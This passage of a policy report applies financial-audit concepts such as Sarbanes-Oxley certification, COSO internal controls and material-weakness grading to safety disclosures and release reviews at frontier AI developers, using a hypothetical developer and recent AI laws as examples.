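The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard covers how a company should run a management system for AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews, and accredited bodies can certify that a company meets it. But the standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities and prescribes no biology test, so a reader could not tell from a certificate whether claim (a) is right.

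Europe has gone furthest in attaching standards to law. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write detailed standards for the EU's AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Those standards cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending, while frontier models fall under a separate Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. They must send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model that poses systemic risk. They must also give external evaluators free access for testing (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

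The developers have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It has published reports on setting thresholds, testing capabilities, reducing risks and using outside assessors. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the forum asked NIST for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models in its planned testing standard. The forum's members know especially well how these tests work, but it describes them as using third-party assessments "where appropriate", which is too vague for an auditor to test.

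Two newer groups come from outside the labs. Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It studies what audit standards should contain and does not sell audits. Its main product so far is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 resembles the limited outside testing that labs buy today, and Kahn describes level 4 as "treaty grade". The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organizations, has produced a standard, AEF-1, for how evaluators should work. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, says it follows the standard by assessing versions as close as possible to the ones developers will deploy.

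Most of this work corresponds to auditing standards or to rules for internal management. Very little of it specifies what a published figure must include, as GAAP does. The best attempt to do so is probably *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), which sets out what developers should report about chemical and biological tests, but it is a research proposal and nobody has to follow it.

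### The proposal for a standing board

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI needs a permanent body to maintain audit standards, and that writing standards without one is "actively harmful". Its main reason is that AI systems change too quickly for fixed standards. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to read and generate images, so an audit standard written for its first version would have missed much of the product a year later. Separate groups also publish overlapping standards, and nobody is responsible for deciding which are out of date.

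Fixed standards can also distort what they measure. If a rule sets a maximum risk score, developers have a reason to aim just below it. If it specifies the test questions, these may leak into training data. A board could replace the questions and issue guidance when a new kind of system appears. Manheim and colleagues want regulators, auditors, developers and affected members of the public to take part. They also want auditors to examine a company's whole development process as well as its finished models.

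The argument for continuing maintenance is strong, and the FASB's regular interpretations support it, but "actively harmful" seems too strong. The International Sustainability Standards Board moved fast because several groups had already published competing standards, and an AI board would want similar material to start from. The comparison with the FASB is also somewhat imprecise, because the FASB writes rules for companies' accounts, while the PCAOB writes the rules for auditing them. AI needs both sets of rules, whether or not one board writes them.

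Manheim and colleagues also point out that a company can pass an audit even if the auditor reports that it is insolvent. Similarly, the board could specify how to report a biology score without deciding what score is too dangerous, which would simplify its job.

### Choices in designing a standard-setter

A private board can hire scarce experts and be partly insulated from electoral politics. In 1973, the SEC cited the private sector's expertise and resources as its reason for relying on the FASB. Government secrecy is another reason to favor a private board. The FASB publishes its drafts, while the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports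 that officials later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them.

The case for a public body is that private ones tend to serve their members. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, concludes that self-regulatory organizations can play only a narrow part and cannot replace public oversight. In July, the Trump administration was considering an AI watchdog modeled on FINRA, the private body that supervises US stockbrokers (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). By late September, it had settled for a commitment by six companies to internal controls and independent audits. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but no means of enforcement was announced (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

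The FASB arrangement partly avoids this dilemma, since private experts write the rules and a public agency can overrule them. It also reduces the legal risk, because US courts are more willing to accept private rule-makers when an agency keeps the final say. But Congress has not given any agency the SEC's role for AI. State agencies could recognize a private standard instead, though three states might each choose a different one.

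Funding is easier to settle in principle. Voluntary funding can start immediately, as it did for AVERI. The organization has raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wants for 14 staff over two years, partly from philanthropists and partly from an AI insurance company with an interest in audits. A levy needs a law, but an unhappy funder would find it harder to stop paying. If ten large developers shared AVERI's target budget equally, each would pay $650,000 a year, or about 0.13% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. With only ten companies paying, the board would still depend more on each one than the FASB does, because the FASB's fee comes from thousands. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to fund and accredit evaluators, since developers now choose their own.

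Detailed rules are easier for auditors to apply and harder for clients to evade with excuses, but they also show companies exactly how far they can go. Before 2001, a company could generally keep certain partnerships' debts off its own accounts if independent outsiders controlled the partnerships and supplied equity worth at least 3% of their assets. Enron designed partnerships around the 3% threshold, and one of them turned out not to meet it. The SEC's 2003 statement asked the FASB to move towards principles where reasonable, and Manheim and colleagues also favor principles, with rules to set minimums. But principles leave more room for disagreement about what they require. OpenAI and its critics could not agree on what OpenAI's own framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, and a broadly worded national standard would invite the same dispute at every developer.

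A similar tension exists over whether all developers should use the same tests. Common tests allow comparisons, but a single outdated one could make every developer look safe. Competing tests let better methods emerge, but they also let a developer pick the most flattering result. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote up an event where evaluators did not settle even how flexible a reporting template should be. For now, the sensible compromise is to fix what developers must report about a test but let them choose the test, and require them to explain any change from the previous year.

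### A draft standard for reporting one capability test

The rules below follow that compromise. They draw on the aims of STREAM and of *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a page where ISED, a Canadian government department, asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to judge a test's quality and, where feasible, repeat it.

1. The developer identifies the exact model version it tested and the version it released. If they differ, it describes the changes and explains why the result still applies.
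2. It publishes the instructions it gave the model and some sample questions. If it withholds the other questions, it describes what they cover and shows all of them to the auditor.
3. It lists the tools the model could use, such as web search or code execution, and any safeguards that were active.
4. It states how many attempts the model had at each question and how it turned them into a score. It also lists every run of the test, including those it abandoned.
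5. It reports right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and gives the score with refusals counted as failures and as successes.
6. It gives a 95% margin of error, states which sources of error the margin covers, and reports how much the score varied between runs.
7. It states the danger threshold and the date on which it set it.

For claim (a), suppose again that the model refused 360 of the 1,200 questions. Under rule 5, the developer would report 492 right answers, 348 wrong ones and 360 refusals. The score would be 41%, plus or minus 2.8 points, if refusals count as failures, and 71%, plus or minus 2.6 points, if they count as successes. Those margins cover only the chance variation from which questions are on the test. They leave out any possible gain from a better prompt or a search tool, which is why rules 2 and 3 require both. Under rule 1, two of the company's 40 reports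 this year would each have to name two versions of the model.

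## Building and testing the developer's internal controls

Unless someone records the exact version of each model when it is tested, the example developer can't meet a reporting rule that requires it to name that version. Company accounts depend on routine records and checks in the same way.

### What section 404 requires

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Enhanced Financial Disclosures*, is the source of both public companies' yearly assessment of their own controls and the auditor's attestation to it. Under subsection (a), management assesses the controls as they stand at the end of the fiscal year. Under subsection (b), the auditor attests to that assessment as part of the ordinary audit.

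Congress exempted smaller companies from subsection (b) in 2010 and many newly listed ones in 2012. The auditor's report is now compulsory, roughly, for companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares and $100 million of revenue. The SEC wants to narrow this a lot. According to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026), only companies whose publicly held shares had been worth $2 billion for two years running would still need one. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* reports the SEC's own estimate that the exempt class would grow from 51.9% of companies to 80.7%. In a comment letter, the law professor Georgiev (2026) objects that Congress meant the exemption for young companies as a temporary on-ramp, and that the SEC would make it the permanent default. (The costs and benefits of the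 auditor's report are a long-running dispute.)

AI developers that sell shares to the public are subject to section 404. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned listing, identifies the company as a "non-accelerated filer", the class exempt from the auditor's report on internal controls. Every newly public company starts in this class, whatever its size, because it must have filed reports for a year before it can leave. Even after a developer leaves the class, the auditor would examine only controls over financial reporting, so the developer's safety reviews could fail completely without changing the auditor's opinion.

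### The COSO framework

Management needs criteria to decide whether its controls are "effective", just as an auditor needs them to judge a safety claim. SEC rules require management to use a recognized framework developed with public comment. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing these controls, requires the auditor to use the same framework as management.

Nearly all US companies use the internal control framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which five accounting and finance associations set up in 1985 to study fraudulent reporting. COSO published the framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. It has five components, and a company's control system counts as effective only if all five are present and work together.

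| COSO component | For the $300,000 revenue figure | For a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Accountants can report an error without fear | Safety reviewers can delay a launch without hurting their careers |
| Risk assessment | Staff identify annual contracts as a place where revenue could land in the wrong year | Staff identify late training as a way for an untested model to reach customers |
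| Control activities | A second employee checks each entry against the contract | The release system blocks a model until a reviewer signs |
| Information and communication | Sales staff tell the accountants about every contract change | Engineers tell reviewers about every new version |
| Monitoring | Internal auditors retest the contract check | Internal auditors compare releases with reviews |

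The control environment is the vaguest of the five components of internal control, but a weak one can make the other four ineffective. In 1999 Enron's board waived the company's conflict-of-interest rules so that the chief financial officer could run partnerships that did business with Enron.

The framework has explicitly covered non-financial reporting since 2013 and has always covered compliance with laws, so a developer could apply it to safety disclosures. It would help the company decide who should check what, but not how difficult a biology test should be.

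### How accountants grade a control failure

A control deficiency exists when a control does not let employees prevent or catch errors in time during their normal work. The fault can be in the control's design or in its operation. A design fault let the example developer's staff test two models only in an earlier version. The company's rule required a review before release but did not tie the reviewer's signature to a particular version, so a changed model could be released even if every reviewer followed the rule. A fault in operation occurs when a control is well designed but someone skips it, or lacks the authority or skill to carry it out. The company needs to know which kind of fault it has because the remedies differ, and retraining reviewers would not have helped with those two models.

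A deficiency is a material weakness if it leaves a "reasonable possibility" that the company's controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement. In accounting, a reasonable possibility is any likelihood greater than remote. A significant deficiency is less severe but important enough to deserve the attention of the people who oversee the company's reporting. Several small deficiencies that affect the same figure can add up to a material weakness.

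The auditor has to judge how likely an error is and how large it could be. Suppose the example developer sells 40 contracts like the October one, and nobody does the second check on any of them. One $900,000 error would be trivial, but without the check all 40 contracts could contain errors, and together they are worth $36 million, about 7% of revenue. The finance chief might compare total revenue with customers' usage each month. Accountants call this a compensating control, and it lowers the deficiency's grade only if it is precise enough to catch a material error.

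The grade does not depend on whether an error has happened. A company can publish correct accounts and still have a material weakness, so finding no errors is not enough for an auditor to conclude that the controls work.

If the auditor finds even one material weakness, it must give an adverse opinion on the company's controls, and investors can read that opinion. The auditor reports significant deficiencies in writing to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, and lesser deficiencies to management. Investors usually hear about neither, so a company has a strong reason to argue that a serious failure was only a significant deficiency.

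### Turning a release rule into a control

The example developer has a policy that no model is released until it passes a safety review. The policy becomes a control only when the company decides who will carry out each step and what record they will leave.

| Element | At the example developer |
|---|---|
| Risk | A model above a danger threshold reaches customers before anyone has examined its test results |
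| Control | The release system refuses any model whose identifier has no signed review |
| Owner | The head of safety review, who does not report to the product team |
| Evidence | A dated signature, the model's identifier, the test results and the reasons for the decision |
| Test | Match every model in the deployment log to a review with the same identifier and an earlier date |

The auditor should start from the deployment log rather than the reviewers' files, because a skipped review leaves no file. With 40 releases, the auditor can check every one instead of sampling.

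AS 2201 ranks asking staff whether they follow the rule as the weakest kind of evidence, and never enough alone. Watching them work is better, reading the records is better still, and repeating the control is best. The auditor could submit a dummy model with no signature and see whether the system blocks it. They could also give a finished file to another qualified reviewer and see whether that person reaches the same decision, which would help expose a reviewer who signs everything within five minutes.

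An automatic block takes fairly little work to audit after the first year. If nobody has changed the software, and the company controls who can change it, the auditor can rely on the earlier test. But some people will have emergency access, and the auditor needs to know who they are and how often they used it.

### Three releases without a review

If, instead of finding two models with version problems, the auditor found a proper review for 37 of the 40 releases and none for the other three, the failure rate would be 7.5%. A control can count as effective without working every time, so the rate alone does not determine the grade. The auditor also has to find out why the reviews are missing and what else could have stopped a dangerous model.

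The PCAOB's first standard on auditing internal controls, issued in 2004 and since replaced, had an appendix of examples that classified the same failure differently depending on the company's circumstances. Failing to review changes to sales contracts was a significant deficiency at a company whose individual sales were small and whose managers would probably notice a large error, but a material weakness at one whose individual sales were large and whose managers' monthly check was too crude.

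The accounting definitions refer to misstated accounts, so an AI auditor has to choose a substitute, such as a false statement in a safety report. Claim (b), that all 40 releases passed the required review, is false even if the three models that did not pass are harmless. If the developer's own staff noticed the error and changed the number to 37 before publication, its reporting controls worked. If the outside auditor had to find the error, accountants would treat that as a sign of a material weakness, provided the error was material. It probably was, since the point of the claim is that there were no exceptions.

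The other candidate is a dangerous model reaching customers. For that, the grade depends on the facts.

| Facts about the three releases | Likely grade |
|---|---|
| They added languages to models that reviewers had already cleared, and automatic tests for every listed danger ran first | Deficiency |
| Reviewers cleared them two days late, while only 50 customers had access | Significant deficiency |
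| They were new models, the only reviewer was on vacation, and nothing else would have stopped them | Material weakness |
| An executive told engineers to bypass the block to meet a launch date | Probably a material weakness |
| The only reviewer was on vacation in April, but the company appointed a deputy in May and missed no review afterwards | No material weakness at year-end, but three breaches during the year |

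The automatic tests in the first row compensate for the missing reviews only because they cover every danger on the developer's list. A biology test alone would not reveal that a model had become good at hacking. In the fourth row, the size of the three releases hardly matters. If an executive can switch the control off, the other 37 models were reviewed only because no executive chose to skip their reviews.

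The last row comes from a difference in timing. Management's assessment under section 404 describes the controls on one day, so a company may report effective controls if it fixes a weakness early enough and can show that the fix works. Under the Illinois Act, the auditor must also report on compliance, and appointing a deputy in May does not correct a failure to comply in April.

If staff later test the three models and find nothing dangerous, the grade stays the same, because it depends on what the missed reviews could have failed to catch. If two of the year's 40 models were above a danger threshold and the three missed reviews fell at random, the chance that at least one dangerous model went unreviewed would be about 15%, which is well above remote. The chance could be higher if the company skips reviews when it rushes to release its most capable models.

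This calculation stops at the release of a dangerous model. An auditor who also asked whether more than 50 people might die or be seriously injured might call the chance remote for any single release, so almost no failure would count as a material weakness. Another might decide that any chance is too high with so much at stake, which would make every missed signature a material weakness. Accounting avoids this problem by grading the risk of a wrong figure, not the risk that investors lose money because of it. For safety controls, the closest equivalent to a wrong figure is a model above the developer's own threshold reaching customers unexamined.

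### Internal audit at an AI developer

The example developer releases a model about every nine days, so an outside auditor who comes once a year will find most problems late. Many large companies also have internal auditors, employees or contractors who test controls throughout the year and report to the board instead of to the managers they check. Internal auditors uncovered WorldCom's fraud. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function and gives newly listed ones a year to set it up. In 2026 the exchange proposed allowing up to five years, and the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's association, asked the SEC to reject the change (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*). Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for internal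 assurance over the largest risks.

A developer setting up such a function has to decide what it will examine, who will do the work, how often, and what they may see.

Internal auditors can examine the models, the systems around them, or the way the company makes decisions. For the release rule, they could rerun the biology test, try to push a dummy model past the block, or read the minutes to check whether the right people had the right information. Reading minutes costs the least and its results stay valid longest, but it can miss a lot. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but hackers exploited a known software flaw that it had left unpatched.

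In-house auditors know the company and keep its sensitive information inside it, but outsiders may doubt their independence. In a small field, they may also have helped build the controls they are assigned to test, in which case they need a cooling-off period first. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the company has to show it sensitive material, and the firm may also want to sell the company consulting. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced internal audit in 2018, then used a mix of in-house and outside auditors, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

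A mixture of in-house and outside auditors is probably the best starting point for an AI developer. The company employs a head of internal audit, who is responsible for the plan and the findings, and hires specialists for particular jobs. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it paired an internal review of its report on sabotage risks with an outside review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR worked mainly from Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but the reviewer has to trust the developer's answers.

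Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. At the example developer, a finding could be nearly 40 releases out of date by the next audit. Full quarterly audits would take a lot of time from the safety staff who answer the auditors' questions, so they make sense mainly after an incident or in the fastest-changing areas. A quick unscheduled review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. For a simple control such as the release block, software can compare every release with its signature as it happens, although somebody then has to check the software. A sensible plan would combine yearly audits of decision-making with continuous checks like this one, and reserve repeat audits for the worst risks.

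Deciding how much access to give auditors is the hardest of these decisions. Organization charts and policies are fairly safe to share, but they show only what the company intends to do. Written procedures let auditors judge a control's design. They need interviews, incident records and system logs to find out whether the control operates, and some tests require access to the model itself. Each additional level of access increases the damage a leak could do. The company can limit the risk with secure rooms, monitored sessions and short access periods. OpenAI, for example, gave the testing group Apollo Research temporary, rate-limited access to the private reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini. If access is too risky even with these precautions, the auditors should say they can give only limited assurance.

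Outside auditors can use some of the internal auditors' work if the internal auditors are competent and objective, though less of it for the riskiest controls. But under AS 2201, management has to confirm that it did not use the outside auditor's tests as a basis for its own assessment.

### What the AI laws leave to the auditor

The Illinois General Assembly requires the outside auditor's report to include a "detailed assessment" of a large developer's internal controls. The assessment must cover whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out its commitments and given them enough power to do so. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has almost the same wording. Neither text names COSO or any other control framework, and neither defines grades of deficiency for this audit.

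The auditor therefore has to decide what the controls are for. The Illinois audit also covers the ban on false statements, so controls over published claims probably count. The federal audit covers only compliance with the developer's framework, so an auditor might leave out the controls that should have caught the error in claim (b). The auditor must also choose whether to assess controls on one date or over the whole year, and whether to give an opinion or only describe what they found. In Illinois, one auditor could report the three missed reviews as a material weakness on the first page, while another could list them near the end as deviations with an explanation. Both reports might satisfy the statute, and differences between the two developers' reports would then reflect the auditors' choices more than the companies' controls.

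Both texts also leave out the requirement in the first half of section 404 that management assess its own controls before the auditor arrives. This seems to be a mistake, because a developer that had to publish its own assessment would have to test the release block itself, and the auditor would have a definite claim to check.

Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist, which is only partly true for internal controls. Any competent accountant could match the deployment log to the signatures, but judging whether a reviewer understood the test results requires someone who knows the models. Until a standard exists, the auditor and the developer could agree to use COSO and adapt the accounting grades. The published report should then specify the kind of error graded, the period covered and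 the definition of a material weakness.

The federal bill uses the term "material weakness" for the largest companies but doesn't define it. Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body that judges whether their safeguards are adequate. An IVO must report any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" it finds. If a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately safeguarded, the IVO can lose its license unless it had reported the relevant problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a reason to report every small flaw, which may make the serious ones hard to find.

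Federal officials could settle some of this if the FRONTIER Act passes, because the bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce set approaches and formats for the required reports. It went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The gaps in the Illinois wording may not matter much if it passes, because the bill would also ban separate state audit requirements. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the Illinois Act among the state laws the ban is meant to reach.

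## Having executives certify the disclosures

A chief executive can fail to ask whether the company's controls work, even when they are well designed. Two sections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act address this by making named executives certify each annual and quarterly report. Section 302 requires a detailed certification, which the SEC enforces in civil cases. Section 906 adds a shorter one with criminal penalties.

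### What the two executives sign

Under section 302, in the U.S. Code, the chief executive and the chief financial officer each certify that:

1. They have reviewed the report.
2. To their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue statement and leaves out nothing that would make its statements misleading.
3. To their knowledge, the accounts and other financial information fairly present the company's condition and results.
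4. They are responsible for the company's controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, have evaluated them and have reported their conclusions.
5. They have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies, material weaknesses and any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.
6. They have disclosed any significant later changes in the controls.

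Items 2 and 3 depend on what the officers know. If a salesperson at the example developer hid a side letter that changed the terms of the October contract, the finance chief could honestly certify the wrong revenue figure. Items 4 and 5, which have no such qualifier, require the finance chief to have set up a system that should reveal side letters and to have checked that it works.

The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put section 302 into effect, forbids even trivial changes to the certification's prescribed wording. It also treats "fair presentation" as broader than compliance with GAAP, so an officer cannot defend misleading accounts by pointing out that they followed the accounting rules. The SEC updated the wording in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003). Among other changes, officers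 now evaluate the controls as of the end of the period, rather than any date in the 90 days before filing.

Section 906 requires a separate statement from the same two officers certifying that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act and fairly presents the company's condition and results. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so willfully, the maximums are $5 million and 20 years.

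Both offenses require the officer to know that the report falls short. Carelessness is not enough, though a jury may treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge. The statute does not define "willfully", but courts in criminal cases usually take it to mean that the person also knew the conduct was unlawful.

### Signatures further down the company

A chief executive cannot check every contract, so many companies first ask managers to certify their own areas, a practice called sub-certification. At the example developer, the head of sales might certify that the accountants have every contract and side letter, and the controller might certify that staff checked the October entry against the agreement. The finance chief reads these statements, follows up on any exceptions and then certifies the disclosures as a whole. The law does not require sub-certification, but the SEC recommended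 that companies have a committee to decide what is material and needs to be disclosed.

The same method would suit safety reports. The head of biology testing could certify the figure of 492 correct answers, and a release engineer could certify that the tested and released versions matched. The engineer would have had to list the two models that staff tested only in an earlier version, or sign a false statement.

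In May 2019 a journalist told First American, a title insurance company, that its website had exposed more than 800 million document images, some containing Social Security numbers. Executives issued public statements without knowing that the company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier and not fixed it. In 2021 the SEC fined the company $487,616 for inadequate disclosure controls, the procedures that bring information to the people who decide what to publish.

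Sub-certification can also become a routine in which managers sign forms at the end of the quarter without checking them, or a way for executives to pass blame downwards. It works better when managers have to confirm specific facts and can report exceptions, and executives should be concerned if nobody ever reports one.

### Whether certification works

Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried for false certification, was acquitted in June 2005. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified that Scrushy knew about the fraud. He denied it, and an Alabama jury found him not guilty on all 36 remaining counts.

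Convictions under section 906 have remained rare. Prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew, and if they can do that, they can usually prove ordinary securities fraud as well, so the section adds little to their case.

Civil cases are easier to win because the standard of proof is lower. Scrushy settled with the SEC in 2007 for $81 million, and in 2009 an Alabama judge ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion in a shareholders' suit. In 2016 a federal appeals court held in *SEC v. Jensen* that the SEC can sue an executive for signing a false certification as well as for failing to sign one. The SEC can also bring a case over internal controls alone. In 2014 it charged two executives of QSGI, a small computer equipment company, with hiding problems in its inventory controls from the auditors while signing the usual certifications. The finance chief settled for $23,000.

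HealthSouth also offers some evidence that requiring a signature can matter. Weston Smith, one of the company's finance chiefs, resisted signing the first certification in August 2002 but eventually gave in. The following March he went to prosecutors, and the fraud was exposed within days. Smith pleaded guilty to false certification, among other charges.

Two studies have tried to measure how investors respond to certification. In June 2002, a month before Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent reports, most of them by August 14. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) compared companies that certified on time with those that did not, and found no significant effect on share prices or trading. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*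 (Hirtle, 2006) examined about 40 large banking groups under the same order. Shares in those that certified early gained roughly half a percent more than the market would predict, with larger gains at banks whose accounts were harder for outsiders to understand. This is a small effect from a small sample, but if both results hold, investors learn from a signature mainly when they cannot judge the company for themselves. AI safety testing is also hard for outsiders to judge.

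Reporting quality improved after 2002. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) found that companies made less use of their discretion over estimates to raise profits, and recorded losses sooner. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) followed US companies from 1987 to 2005 and also found less manipulation through estimates after the act, but more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a profit target. Neither study can isolate the effect of certification, because the new audit regulator, tougher penalties and the shock of Enron all arrived at about the same time.

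So the case for certification depends more on what executives do before they sign than on the threat of prison. The evidence that certification changes what they do is suggestive, and much of it comes from a single unusual year.

### New York's cybersecurity certificate

Since 2018, banks, insurers and other companies licensed by New York's Department of Financial Services have had to certify each year that they follow its cybersecurity rule. This is a closer precedent for AI than the certification of financial reports, because the executives certify technical safeguards.

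Under Section 500.17 of the New York Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity rule, as amended in 2023, a company must file one of two forms by April 15 each year. It can certify that it materially complied with the rule during the previous calendar year, based on sufficient evidence. Otherwise, it must acknowledge that it did not, identify the sections it failed to meet, describe how far it fell short, and either give a timetable for fixing the problems or confirm that it has fixed them. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign the form, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years.

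The second form is a useful addition because the original rule only let a company certify compliance, so one with a single serious gap had to choose between a false certificate and no certificate. The department has penalized false certificates, and in two cases the companies paid rather than the people who signed. National Securities Corporation, a broker, paid $3 million in 2021 after certifying compliance for a year in which it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication. In 2022 the cruise company Carnival, which held New York licenses to sell insurance, paid $5 million over failings that included three years of improper certificates.

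The same department will house New York's new AI office, so the state already has staff who know how to run such a system.

### Who signs under the AI laws

None of the three state AI laws requires an executive to sign a framework or a transparency report. Illinois requires only the lead auditor to sign, "certifying the results of the audit". The FRONTIER Act would require the same for its compliance audit. It would also require an IVO's lead partner to certify that the assessment report is accurate and complete, that the IVO was qualified and had no conflicts of interest, and that the work followed federal rules.

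An outsider would therefore sign to confirm having checked the company's claims, but nobody inside the company would sign for the claims themselves. Illinois will require large developers to name three contacts in a yearly ownership filing, but the main contact's job is to receive inquiries. The EU's AI Act requires a signed declaration of conformity for high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models as such, and the signer need not be a senior executive.

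The AI laws instead ban false statements. California and New York use much the same wording as Illinois, while the U.S. House of Representatives bill has two narrower bans, one covering transparency reports and the other covering the report that a very large developer would send the government after each IVO assessment. That report would include the main findings and the IVO's opinion on the developer's response.

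| | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act: transparency reports | FRONTIER Act: post-assessment reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | All on catastrophic risk, large ones also on following their frameworks | All | Very large |
| Statements covered | Any, wherever made | Only those in the report | Only those in the report |
| Must the error be material? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must the developer know? | No | Yes | No |
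| Good-faith exception | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers | $1 million per day | $1 million per day |

The word "knowingly" matters a great deal for claim (b), that all 40 releases passed the required safety review. Suppose the framework required a review of the exact version released, and the chief executive believed the claim and repeated it without asking for the list. The Illinois exception protects a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable, and a court might well find the chief executive's belief unreasonable. The federal ban on false transparency reports covers only statements that are knowingly false, so ignorance would be a defense in itself. The federal good-faith exception is almost redundant, since a developer can hardly make a statement in good faith while knowing it to be inaccurate.

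It is also unclear whose knowledge would count as the company's. The engineers knew that two models had changed after testing, but the people who wrote the reports may not have. American courts disagree about when they can combine what different employees knew and attribute it all to the company. A signature backed by sub-certifications would reduce this problem, because an identifiable person would receive the facts before publication.

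The Illinois General Assembly has created another way for executives to learn of problems. A large developer must let safety staff report concerns anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These whistleblower duties start on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). After that, an executive whose staff have complained about untested models will find it harder to claim not to have known.

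### What changes when a developer goes public

Alphabet and Meta are already public companies, so their chief executives sign section 302 certifications every quarter. Anthropic's chief executive would start signing them after its planned listing. The SEC's certification rule applies to periodic reports, not to the Form S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026. The Securities Act of 1933 instead lets investors sue the company over a material misstatement in the S-1 without proving intent. They can also sue the executives and directors who signed it, but these signers have a defense if they investigated reasonably and believed the statement.

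Once the quarterly reports begin, the two officers will have to certify more than the accounts. The SEC wrote its 2002 rule so that officers would vouch for "material non-financial information", and it expects disclosure controls to pick up developments and risks that affect the business. A dangerous test result that might delay a major model would plausibly qualify, so the company would need a reliable way to get that result from the testers to the finance chief. The controls must also cover current reports, which companies file between quarters, even though nobody certifies those.

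Weak disclosure controls can be a violation even if the company has published nothing false, as Mondaq's *Section 302 of the Sarbanes Oxley Act of 2002* explains. In 2023 the game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million, partly because it lacked an adequate system for passing complaints of workplace misconduct to the people who prepared its filings. The SEC did not allege that any of those filings was misleading.

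Courts may not go as far as the SEC did in that settlement. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, and its head of security, Timothy Brown, who had signed internal sub-certifications. In July 2024 a judge threw out most of the case. The judge rejected the claim about disclosure controls because mistakes in handling two incidents did not show a defective system, but let one fraud claim continue over a statement on the company's website that described its security as much better than employees believed it was. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025. Still, the ruling on the website statement suggests that a safety report could also lead to a fraud claim if investors relied on it, whether or not anyone certified it.

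*The LLM Public Offering* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2026) argues that existing SEC rules already compel much of what frontier developers should disclose, and that the SEC should use its comments on filings to settle what is material for AI companies. That would help, but under securities law, materiality depends on what matters to investors. If a developer skipped a test on two models and no harm resulted, the omission might not affect its share price. Section 302 also doesn't apply to private developers, although the general ban on securities fraud covers sales of private shares.

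### A certification for the example developer

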